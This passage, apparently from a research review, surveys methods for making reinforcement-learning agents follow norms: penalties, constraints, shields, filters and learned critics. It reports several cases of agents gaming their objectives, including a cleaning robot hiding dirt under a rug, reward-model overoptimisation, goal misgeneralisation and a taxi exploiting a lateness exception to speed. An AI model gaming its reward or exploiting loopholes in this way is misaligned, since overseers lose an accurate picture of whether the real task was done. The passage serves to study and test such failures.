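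Unexpectedly, the agents' average scores fell as the budget rose, from 34.2 points with a budget of one kill to 34.0 with two and 33.2 with four. Singh and colleagues infer that most of the temptation lies in the first kill. But the weighted agent in the table earned 35.3 points with at most about 1.2 kills per episode. That performance would be worth at least 34 under the utility with a budget of four, so a better policy was available and training didn't find it. Discounting may be the cause, because the step rewards add up exactly to the episode's utility only when γ is 1. At the 0.99 used in the main runs, the researchers measured distortions of up to 3 or 4 points of return.

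Each setting had only three training runs, so the estimates of how many points compliance loses are imprecise. Compared with the unconstrained agent, the per-episode agent lost 2.90 ± 1.06 points and the Lagrangian agent lost 2.72 ± 1.70. These results are consistent with the paper's claim that the tighter control loses no additional points, but also with an additional loss of a point or more.

The results for Sustainability are less reliable. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations per episode in its worst tenth of episodes, against 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. The per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55%. The per-episode agent's two figures can't both describe a single pool of episodes, because if a tenth of the episodes contain at least two violations, the worst tenth must average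 at least two. Both figures can be correct only if they are averages over training runs that behaved very differently. Singh and colleagues report that one Sustainability run collapsed, but they also write that every method family converged without collapse.

### A utility learned from examples

Singh and colleagues also tried to learn the per-episode utility instead of specifying it by hand. They collected game scores and violation counts from agents they had already trained, used their own rule to label the better episode in each pair, and fitted a small neural network to those labels, which they call a distilled utility. Because the labels came from their rule and not from human raters, the experiment tests whether a network can recover a known standard.

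In No Killing, the distilled utility worked about as well as the strict written one, with a return of 31.1 against 30.9. Its weakness appeared in Proportional Force, where even the unconstrained agent rarely killed at a distance and no training episode had more than one violation. For a game score of 40, the network gave one violation a utility of −26.2 and three violations −21.9, so an agent that had already committed one violation could improve its utility by committing two more. A learned measure of wrongdoing needs examples of serious wrongdoing, which designers of a real system may not have and shouldn't create.

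### Text adventures with moral labels

Text games allow a much wider range of conduct than a grid world. For the 2021 Jiminy Cricket benchmark, Hendrycks and colleagues labelled the morally relevant events in the source code of 25 Infocom text adventures, which runs to over 400,000 lines. The work took a team of students six months. Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

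An agent that gets further in a game has more chances to do harm, and some games require harm. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also divide an agent's total immorality by the percentage of the game it completes, so a lower score is better. This ratio can favour the agent that does more harm. An agent with an immorality of 6 that completes 4% of a game scores 1.5, while an agent with an immorality of 4 that completes 2% scores 2. They report that their artificial conscience, which penalises action values based on a language model's moral judgements, substantially reduced immoral behaviour with similar progress through the games.

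Pan and colleagues followed in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a list of actions, and labels mark gains in power, losses in other characters' wellbeing, and ethical violations such as deception and killing. The benchmark measures power by money, physical impact, social influence and effects on wellbeing. Pan and colleagues also trained an agent with a newer artificial conscience that penalises actions for immorality, power-seeking and harm to wellbeing.

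### Penalties in training against a filter in use

Mujtaba and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI in November 2025 to compare that conscience with test-time policy shaping, which averages a trained agent's action probabilities with those of an ethical classifier. They chose ten of the 30 test games, mainly for how many kinds of violation they contain, and trained an agent for each. Points are a percentage of those available. The violation counts are on a scale where a random player scores 100:

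| Agent | Points | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 29.67 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.65 | 106 |
| Filter with 20% of the weight | 19.2 | 106 |
| Filter with 50% of the weight | 15.6 | 100 |
| Filter alone | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random player | 11.98 | 100 |

The researchers claim that the filter achieved better alignment than the conscience, and it does produce fewer violations once it has half the weight. But the conscience cut violations by about a third while losing 2 points, and the filter lost more than 10 points for the same reduction. The half-weight filter lost another 3.6 points in going from 106 violations to 100. The filter alone scored no better than the random player and committed only 5% fewer violations. The filter is still useful for someone who must keep an existing agent without retraining it. For someone who can retrain, the conscience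 looks better on these figures unless small further reductions in violations are worth a large loss of points.

The filter may reduce violations partly by making the agent play worse. The agent trained for points commits more violations than a random player because the games often reward them, so anything that makes its choices more random should reduce its violations. To measure the classifiers' own contribution, researchers would have to mix the trained policy with random choices in the same proportions and compare the results.

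The classifiers reduced the violations they targeted. An agent under the full control of the killing classifier killed half as often as the random player, and one under the deception classifier deceived about two-thirds as often. However, Mujtaba and colleagues steered a different agent for each attribute and reported its score only on that attribute, so no single agent achieved all the low scores in their table. The artificial conscience was tested with one agent in each game, so its scores of 102 for killing and 98 for deception describe the same behaviour. The totals in the table above are averages over the separately steered agents.

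Steering on one attribute can also make another worse. In these games, killing tended to fall as deception and spying rose, probably because the alternative to a violent option is often a dishonest one. Even an oracle that used the benchmark's own labels instead of a classifier still had 82 total violations when it minimised one attribute at a time, and it scored 13.1 points.

False alarms help explain the lost points. The classifiers detect about 90% of violations on average, but violations are rare, so most warnings are wrong. Based on the reported scores, only about one in nine warnings about killing was correct, and about one in 75 warnings about unfairness. Mujtaba and colleagues regard false alarms as less harmful than missed violations, which is reasonable for killing, but each false alarm steers the agent away from a harmless action that may have earned points.

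The results also varied widely between games. For the agent trained only for points, killing averaged 162 across the ten games, with a standard deviation of 190. The reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and the pursuit of money were not statistically significant.

Adding the filter to the agent with the artificial conscience gave little benefit. With 20% of the weight, the filter lowered total violations from 106 to 104 but also cut points from 27.65 to 18.3. By contrast, in Neufeld's games, adding a supervisor to an agent trained with penalties improved both compliance and the score. Her supervisor intervened only against forbidden actions, whereas this filter changes the action probabilities in every scene.

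Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the filter so that it favoured violations. With 80% of the weight on the reversed classifiers, the agents with an artificial conscience reached 163 for killing and 162 for deception, with a separate steered agent for each figure. Penalties during training therefore did not protect against a filter that someone added later.

### Comparisons that include a shield

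*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward term, a Lagrangian constraint and two kinds of shield in a simulated city. The agent drives across a grid to a fixed goal. About half the episodes take place at school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. One of the two maps also has a military zone that is always forbidden. On the other map, the car repeats its last move 30% of the time regardless of what the agent chooses, so braking late can fail.

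An ordinary one-step shield checks only the next action. Ascari and colleagues let the agent choose among options, which are longer courses of action such as driving to the next intersection. They estimate the probability that a whole option is safe by multiplying the safety probabilities of its steps and averaging over the ways it could unfold. A critic learns these estimates from experience. For the courier, entering the narrow lane would be safe as a single step, but driving to its far end would have a safety probability of zero because that option finishes in the garden. Although the method is called a shield, it is a multiplying soft filter applied during training, and it lacks the formal guarantee of an exact shield.

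On the map with the military zone, a shielded agent that learned the critic and the policy together committed 87% fewer violations during training than the same kind of agent without a shield, and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian agent. With a critic trained beforehand, violations were close to zero. These are averages over ten training runs per method. However, the pretrained critic learned from earlier driving, which can itself involve violations. Ascari and colleagues also assume that the safety rules are correct and the sensors are free of noise.

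The agents have little reason to break a rule once they have learned the map. An episode ends at the first violation, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so an agent that breaks a rule gets no reward. The experiment therefore measures accidental violations during learning. It doesn't test whether an agent will give up reward to comply, which the vegan Pac-Man games do test.

A shield also uses information that CPO and Lagrangian methods don't need. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) prove that their agent keeps its risk below a stated limit throughout training, but they assume that engineers know the probabilities of every transition that matters to safety. If a shield performs better in such a comparison, the result reflects both its placement and the extra information.

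*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reduces this advantage by having the shield learn how the environment works. It uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate how uncertain their predictions are. Once the models were well calibrated, the shielded agent was safe in every test environment, and in seven cases out of ten it earned the highest reward among the methods that never broke the safety constraint. That ranking excludes any constrained agent that earned more but occasionally broke the constraint. The safety result also provides little evidence about the early period, when the models are still poor.

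*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compared shielding with a plain penalty. An agent had to cross a grid with slippery squares near lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, while the shielded agent had few accidents and earned a high reward early. In a second task, where an adversary chased the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape reliably. The penalty was only as large as the reward for reaching the goal, and a larger one might have worked better, at least in the lava task.

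In a snake game in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, all the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Combining the two placements, by also giving the agent −100 for each action the shield blocked, worked slightly better than the shield alone for one of the two risk thresholds. The shield kept both agents from trying the blocked actions, so the improvement came from what the agent learned about those actions from the penalties.

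Without such a signal, an agent may learn nothing from its shield, like the courier trained under a mask. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a shield enforced an obligation while the agent's policy updates followed only the task reward. The policy itself became no more likely to satisfy the obligation as training went on.

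## Stress tests for reward hacking and unfamiliar situations

Most of the agents in those comparisons faced the same environment in testing as in training. Stress tests are harsher because they make an agent optimise harder against an imperfect score, change its surroundings or switch off a safeguard.

### When the score rises and the outcome gets worse

Osei (2026) built a small world in which reward hacking is easy to measure in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward is the number of squares that don't look dirty to a sensor, which starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of loads of dirt that reach the bin, up to 4.

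An agent trained only on the proxy finished with a proxy score of 23 and a true score of 0. Osei penalised a second agent by 2 whenever it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. This agent also had a proxy score of 23, and its true score was 2.

A gap of 23 to 0 looks enormous, but 20 of those points were there before the robot moved. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends subtracting the starting gap for this reason, and warns against comparing gaps between benchmarks that use different scales. On this measure the gap grew by 3 for the first agent and by 1 for the second. (Osei's own accounts list a proxy gain of only 2 for the first agent, which doesn't fit a start of 20 and a finish of 23.)

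The remaining gap of 1 means that the second agent ended the episode holding a load it never delivered. This is one of the two exploits the penalty was meant to stop, so the penalty does not seem to have eliminated the gaming, although Osei concludes that it did. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true score drifted back towards that of the unpenalised agent, so the penalty alone may not be enough. Osei also had to know both exploits in advance to design the penalty, and designers of real robots seldom do.

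Learned rewards can fail more gradually. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied language models, whose actions are the answers they write. A "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, and proxy reward models were trained on its judgements. As optimising for the proxy score moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that point, then levelled off or fell.

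More comparisons raise the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers, then generated up to 8,192 answers to each test question and kept the one the proxy rated highest. The best achievable gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under exact proportionality, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but straight-line growth fitted much worse.

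Aouad and colleagues measured the peak in true performance, but not the decline after it. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used a model to measure true performance. For designers who learn an ethical reward from ratings, the practical lesson is to limit how far training can move the policy from its starting point, based on how much data they have.

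*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests three faulty rewards in a small environment, each made by adding a bonus to three transitions. The policies optimal for these rewards ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return, while the reference policy ranked at the 40th. The researchers chose the bonuses to produce bad policies, so the experiment shows that a few wrong entries can do this much damage, but not how often real rewards fail this badly.

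### Errors in cost and safety critics

An error in a safety critic can be more dangerous than one of the same size in a task critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that a task critic can be wrong about every value without changing the agent's choice, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. But the agent checks a safety critic's estimate against a limit, so the value itself matters. If the limit is 0.5 expected violations and a route's true value is 0.6, an estimate of 0.4 allows the courier to take that route, even if the critic ranks all the routes correctly.

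*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies such underestimates as a key cause of violations during training, even when a safe optimal policy exists. This would make sense if training pushes the actor toward actions the critic underestimates, but a critic that was too low everywhere would have a similar effect. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by comparing the critic's error on random actions with its error on the actions the actor selects.

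One remedy is to train several critics and treat their disagreement as a warning. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses the mean estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose three critics estimate the violations on the courier's route at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean of 0.43 is within the limit of 0.5, but adding one standard deviation gives 0.56, so the courier avoids the route. This rules out some safe options, as does the deliberately pessimistic critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. Disagreement also reveals only the errors that the critics don't share. If all three learned from a detector that never reports trespass in one garden, they will all rate that garden as harmless.

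### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent that learns to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin is always in the same position. When the researchers move it, the agent still avoids obstacles skilfully but heads for the coin's usual position. The reward was for collecting the coin, but during training, going to that position earned just as much.

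Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its capabilities outside its training conditions but pursues a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an example in which an agent is meant to visit rewarding points but learns to imitate a demonstrator, so it would follow a demonstrator that led it astray.

The courier that kept to the road because the garden was always muddy has the same fault. Suppose mud lowers the task return for crossing the garden to 4, and each trespass carries a penalty of 5. The road returns 7, so it is the better route with or without the penalty, and we can't tell from training whether the courier has learned to avoid mud or private land. In a new town with dry gardens, a courier that has learned to avoid only mud will trespass on every trip and deliver its parcels quickly.

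*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, where the agent becomes incompetent. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a better model of the world helps an incompetent agent but can make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. For example, better maps would help a courier with the wrong goal find more dry gardens to cross.

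Training in many random environments, known as domain randomisation, doesn't reliably solve the problem. If one training town in 1,000 has a dry garden, a courier that crosses the garden gets 5 in that town instead of 7, but its average reward falls by only 0.002. Ordinary training may never correct such a small loss. Regret-based training looks for environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, so it would concentrate on the town with the dry garden. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained by domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal, while those trained with regret-based methods were more robust. The regret-based methods did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and they can help only if the designers' simulator can produce a dry garden.

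### Constrained agents in new conditions

Constraints learned in training can fail when the dynamics change. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight constrained algorithms in a diabetes simulator. Each agent recommended insulin doses and meals. It trained on one simulated patient for its age group and type of diabetes, then advised patients it had not trained on, whose bodies absorbed and used insulin differently. The researchers measured true performance as the share of time the patient's blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and kept this measure separate from the training reward and cost.

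| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% |
| FOCOPS, another constrained method | 88.1% | 75.4% |
| Projection-based CPO | 36.7% | 38.8% |

Seven of the eight algorithms met the researchers' 80% target on the training patients but missed it on new patients, where they scored 8 to 13 percentage points lower. The eighth, projection-based CPO, controlled glucose poorly in both groups. The benchmark has no agent with a fixed penalty, so it can't show whether constraints generalise better or worse than reward terms.

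Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, found a different result with simulated robots. In training they varied gravity, mass, friction and other physical parameters between 0.3 and 1.7. They tested with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. CPO still had few violations, although it earned less reward than the better methods. CPO may have kept to its constraint because it had trained under a wide range of physical conditions with direct access to the parameters, whereas each diabetes agent had trained on only one patient.

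A method that corrects unsafe actions with a learned cost critic did poorly in all four tasks even during training, particularly where obstacles appeared in random positions. Under the new physics, it was among the methods that failed to consistently balance reward and safety. Replacing a learned constraint with a learned critic therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings.

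### Filters that adapt to the new conditions

Both studies also tested a filter that predicts what an action will do under current conditions. In the diabetes simulator, it forecasts each patient's glucose for up to two hours and lowers the probability of actions that would take glucose out of range. It adjusts its forecasts to the patient's recent readings, so it uses information that the trained policy doesn't.

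For unseen patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the filter raised time in range by 13.5 percentage points to 95.1% with CPO, and by 14.2 points to 93.0% with the Lagrangian agent. The gains were smaller for patients with type 1 diabetes, at 4.7 points with CPO and 8.1 with the Lagrangian agent. For type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose by only 4.5 points with the Lagrangian agent, and glucose became more variable.

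The filter barely helped projection-based CPO, whose time in range stayed below 46%. The filter can only reweight actions that the policy proposes, so it can't help much when they are all bad. A simpler filter with fixed glucose thresholds often did worse than no filter. It gave too much insulin for high glucose, then a meal for the resulting low, so the patient's glucose swung up and down.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng prove that an action the filter permits is safe with a stated probability if the forecast is accurate enough. But the filter is soft, so the agent may still take an action the filter penalises. They also switch the forecasts off when glucose is between 60 and 80, a range that contains the clinical limit of 70, to stop the filter overreacting to noise.

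In the robot experiments, the filter estimates the present physics from recent movements and widens its safety margin when its predictions have been poor. Combined with a training method that discourages costly actions, it gave a good balance of reward and safety under the new physics. The extra checks took effect in 7% to 29% of steps and lengthened each episode's running time by between 5% and 45%. The theorem behind it limits the long-run rate of violations to

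δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that a prediction falls outside its margin and ε is how often no action passes the check. At the 2% used for δ, the limit is 2% if a safe action is always available, but 11.8% if none is available one time in ten.

### Shields with incomplete models

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests shields that start without the transition probabilities. The shield is given the possible outcomes of each action and estimates their probabilities as the agent explores. The researchers recompute the shield from the latest data every 1,000 episodes. They compared shielded agents with an unshielded agent that received penalties for violations, so the experiment also tests a penalty term in the reward.

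In an environment called Crossroads, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but is risky. The agent with penalties alone had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode, and the adaptive shield reduced this to 0.0%. In Gravity, where an agent visits checkpoints near a dangerous well, the chance was 99.2% with penalties alone and about 4% with the shield. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the difference.

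Ignorance of the probabilities was expensive. A shield that knew them allowed a similar risk in Gravity, 4.5%, but its agent earned 19.9, compared with 8.3 under the adaptive shield. The shield's lookahead, the number of future steps over which it calculates risk, also had a large effect:

| Lookahead in steps | Unsafe episodes, Crossroads | Unsafe episodes, Gravity | Reward, Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
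| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

The shield gave no protection in Crossroads at 75 steps or fewer. It had the same weakness as the mask that lets the courier enter the lane because entering breaks no norm.

Caution about unknown probabilities didn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early on, and the shield kept it there because it had little data on the alternatives and so rated them as riskier. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent's random exploratory moves ignore the shield, which gives up some safety in training for better data. These worlds never change, so the results cover learning an unfamiliar world but not handling changes after training.

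A shield guarantees nothing in an environment that breaks its assumptions, as *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) states. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes its own shield's behaviour as undefined in that case. Its driving simulator experiments used a conservative model that matched the simulator most of the time, which was enough to enforce the rules.

Faulty perception causes similar trouble. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), an agent can reach a "stuck" state that isn't yet unsafe but offers no action the shield classifies as safe. The agent may then do anything, so the proof has to assume that such states never occur. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) gives a guarantee that weakens with time, because the probabilities of staying safe at each step are multiplied together. If that probability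 is 99% per step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 100 steps is only 37%. The guarantee also holds only if the true pattern of perception errors is among those the designers allowed for.

Errors can make a shield too strict as well as too lax. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* notes that an inaccurate shield may discard actions that are both safe and optimal. Counting violations wouldn't reveal this mistake, but a drop in task return might.

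### Taking the shield away

Removing a safeguard shows how much of the safe behaviour the agent has learned for itself. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a snake game in which one agent's reward encouraged it to cut off a rival snake, a reckless way to win. The researchers trained versions of this agent with and without a shield, and every 10,000 steps they played 1,000 games with the shield off.

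The shielded agents earned more reward during training, but once the shield was off, the agent trained without one outperformed all of them, including those penalized for every action the shield blocked. The penalized agents had learned to avoid danger less well than the unshielded agent, which had experienced collisions during training.

The likely reason is that a penalty marks an action as bad without letting the agent experience what follows. The unshielded agent also visits dangerous positions and practices escaping from them. That practice involves real failures, which matter little in a snake game but are unacceptable in a hospital. Withdrawing the shield gradually, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proposes, would still allow some of these failures. Where failures are serious, engineers should leave the shield on and treat its loss as an emergency,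 however well the agent has performed under supervision.

### New places and new moral questions

In an unfamiliar situation, each placement relies on something different to carry the norm:

| Placement | What carries the norm in use | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward term or cost constraint | The trained policy | The courier has learned to avoid mud instead of private land |
| Value-function prior | Whatever remains of the initial estimates | Experience has overwritten them, or they say nothing useful about a new garden |
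| Ethical critic | Learned estimates of violations | The critic underestimates the risk in a garden unlike those it trained on |
| Action mask or shield | The detector and, for a shield, the model | The map omits a garden, or the model omits a gust of wind |
| Post-hoc policy filter | The detector and the policy underneath | The detector is wrong, or the policy has no good alternative to offer |

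The experiments don't cover these rows equally. They test constraints, shields and filters under changed or unknown dynamics, along with a few reward terms and learned cost critics. None tests a value-function prior or a critic trained on explicitly moral judgements, though such tests may exist elsewhere. Most of the norms tested are uncontroversial, such as avoiding collisions and keeping glucose in range.

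Nearly all of these tests changed the place or the physics but kept the norm the same. Shields can handle this easier kind of unfamiliarity well. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) adapts a robot's shield as new obstacles come into view and treats everything the robot can't yet see as unsafe. The robot was safe in every test, as the method's proof implies. A courier with this kind of shield could keep out of every marked garden in a town it had never visited.

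The shield would not help if the courier's designers gave it a drone. Flying over a garden may or may not be trespass, and a rule about ground coordinates would give an answer nobody has considered. The same problem arises if someone lies injured behind the fence. A mask would keep the courier out, while a trained policy might enter or stay out, depending on which features of the scene resemble its training. A learned detector can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, as Singh and colleagues' distilled utility was when it scored repeated violations that were not in its training data.

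Tests of such cases need a different true measure, because an evaluator who counts breaches of the original rule gives a perfect score to the courier that leaves the injured person behind. Somebody has to judge what the courier should have done, and people may disagree.

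## Evidence on whether an agent's ethics can be read and explained

Counting violations reveals a fault only after the agent has met the situation that exposes it. If people could read the courier's ethics, they might learn before anyone was hurt that it would leave an injured person behind the fence. They could try to read the norm the designers stated, the reason for a single choice, or the norms the trained policy follows in practice. Some of these can be readable in an agent even when others aren't.

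A reward term is often easy to read as a statement of a norm, such as "lose 2.9 points for each trespass". But a courier trained with that penalty still crosses the garden every day, and a reader can't predict this without knowing that the garden route is worth 3 points more than the road. Even a penalty large enough to prevent trespass may not describe the policy. The courier that learned to avoid mud was trained with a penalty for trespass, but its policy doesn't take into account whether land is private.

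A mask explains part of a single choice. Suppose the mask forbids only the garden, and the courier takes the road, worth 7, instead of the strip, worth 8. An engineer can point to the rule that barred the garden, but that rule doesn't explain why the courier didn't take the strip. The courier may have rarely tried the strip in training. A normative supervisor has the same limit, and so does policy orchestration, where an observer can see which of two policies made a move but not why that policy made it.

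A separate ethical critic gives a reader two numbers for each action. Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi that is close to a waiting customer and to a parking spot:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi discards the two actions with a violation and takes the better of the rest, driving at 50 km/h. A reader can see that it gave up 40 points by not stopping. But the numbers don't show that stopping breaks a parking rule while driving at 70 km/h breaks the speed limit. Alcaraz suggests giving each norm its own violation signal, which would solve this. The numbers would still be a critic's learned predictions, which can be wrong.

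### Checking what an optimal policy guarantees

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check which norms an agent's reward commits it to. They use a logic of action in which an agent "sees to it that" something is true if the agent's choice guarantees it. The agent has a strategic obligation to see to something if every policy that is optimal for its reward guarantees it. The guarantee can be about a probability, for example that the chance of ever trespassing is below 1%.

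As in Makarova and Abbas's logic, an obligation follows from what is optimal, so an agent whose reward favoured trespass could have an obligation to trespass. The check shows designers whether the obligations their reward creates are the ones they wanted. It has three steps:

1. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, calculates the optimal policy from a model of the environment.
2. The program deletes every action that this policy doesn't take. This leaves a Markov chain, a model that contains chance but no choices.
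3. Storm, an existing model checker, calculates whether the required statement is true of the chain.

The program finds that a courier with a penalty of 2.9 is certain to trespass, while one with a penalty of 3.1 passes. The check therefore detects a difference that a reader could not see in the stated norm.

At exactly 3, both routes are optimal, so by definition the courier has no obligation to stay out of the garden. But the program breaks the tie by keeping only one policy. If it keeps the road policy, it reports an obligation that the courier doesn't have. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the algorithm could check all the optimal policies instead.

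The method can also show what an agent would do after something has gone wrong. In one small test world, a drone heads for a checkpoint in a high wind that may blow it north towards a playground. The researchers forced it north, then checked whether it had an obligation to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 0.6. Engineers could similarly put the courier inside the garden and check whether it then rings the owner's bell.

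If a policy fails the check, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adjust the policy and leave the reward unchanged, which makes it easy to see how much utility the agent loses by complying. The drone's best policy for its delivery task has an expected utility of 142. Their most successful adjustment avoids the playground with a probability of about 0.75 and has an expected utility of almost 120. Designers can see that meeting this obligation lowers expected utility by about 22 and decide whether 0.75 is strict enough.

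A larger test used a model of cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Checking an obligation took between 21 and 25 seconds on a computer with 16 GB of memory. This is fast, but the number of possible states doubles with every yes-or-no fact in the model, so thirty such facts give about a billion states. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of states, one check would take nearly six days, and the model wouldn't fit in that computer's memory.

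A more basic problem is that the program checks the optimal policy for a model, which may differ from the policy in the trained network. The cart-pole model came from recordings of a random policy. The experiment measured running times and didn't compare the checker's answers with the behaviour of a trained agent. A courier whose training stopped early could pass the check and still trespass. Engineers could instead build the Markov chain from the trained network's choices. The result would describe the real policy, as far as the model of the environment was accurate.

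### Duties derived from ranked reasons

Dargasz builds the reasons into the agent. A reasoning unit, separate from the networks that control movement, contains default rules that link morally relevant facts to duties. For the delivery robot on the bridge, one rule links "someone is in the water" to a duty to rescue them, and another links "someone is on the bridge" to a duty not to push them off. The unit can also rank the rules. At each step it finds the duties that follow from the current facts and, if the robot can't fulfil them all, uses the ranking to decide which take precedence. The shield and the rescue network then act on these duties.

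The agent learns its rules from correction. If it delivers its parcel while someone drowns, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the unit adds the missing rule. The judge can correct the ranking in the same way. A correction applies to every later situation with the same morally relevant facts, whereas the agent may need many repetitions of a penalty before its policy changes.

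A person can list these rules and name the fact and the rule behind a particular duty. This can expose a bad rule before the robot acts on it. Suppose a judge has taught the robot to rank rescuing above not pushing. The two facts cover whether someone is in the water and whether someone is on the bridge, but not how many people. A reader can therefore predict that the robot would be willing to push three people into the river to reach one. If the same priority existed only in a network's weights, people would probably have to test that case to discover the problem.

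The rules don't describe the rescue network, so they could stay the same even if the network failed to reach a drowning person. In addition, the judge in Dargasz's prototype was a rule-based program that simulated human feedback, so it is still unclear whether the design can learn a sensible ranking from people who disagree or make mistakes.

### Norms settled by argument

In Alcaraz's pipeline, people can read why a norm did or didn't apply. Each stakeholder has an avatar, a small model of the arguments the stakeholder would raise about each norm and which arguments defeat others. Suppose a norm forbids stopping on the road, and a taxi has stopped there beside an almost empty car park. The taxi company's avatar includes the argument that taxis are an exception. The police avatar includes the argument that there is parking nearby, which defeats the exception, so the norm applies and the judging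 program records a violation.

The program settles such disputes by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting the arguments they attack, and repeating this until nothing changes. With 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks between them, this took 6 milliseconds on average.

As in AJAR, the debate explains the verdict on the taxi's conduct but not the policy the taxi learns from that verdict. Alcaraz also proposes removing the avatars after training to keep the stakeholders' information private, and reconnecting them if the taxi causes an accident. Investigators could then establish which norms applied at the time, but they would still have to work out why the taxi acted as it did.

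One experiment tested whether the trained policy responds to a norm. Alcaraz added a switch to the taxi's observations that could make the speed limit apply even when an exception held, and turned it on at random with 10% probability. In the runs Alcaraz observed after training, the taxi obeyed the limit when the switch was on. This is better evidence than a readable norm alone, because changing the norm changed the behaviour as expected.

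In another part of the thesis, an algorithm learns the argument graph from examples, so nobody has to write it. Two versions of the algorithm each reached 98.4% accuracy on dilemmas about whom to spare in traffic. When the choice was between two people crossing legally and five crossing illegally, both versions spared the two. One version's explanation was that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was equal on both sides. The other's was only that they were crossing legally, which nothing in its graph could override. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show which explanation is closer to the reasons behind the original judgements. Alcaraz assessed the quality of the explanations on two dilemmas, without human participants.

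### Exceptions that an agent creates for itself

An agent can exploit an exception that looks reasonable. In one version of Alcaraz's taxi world, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late and may exceed the speed limit. The taxi loses 1 point for each step with a passenger at normal speed and 0.5 at high speed, but loses nothing while waiting without a passenger. The trained taxi waited for evening and then drove fast, earning the highest possible reward with no recorded violations.

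Each verdict in this case was correct and easy to explain, because it was evening, the taxi had a passenger and the exception applied. The fault was in the policy as a whole, and Alcaraz found it by observing the trained agent.

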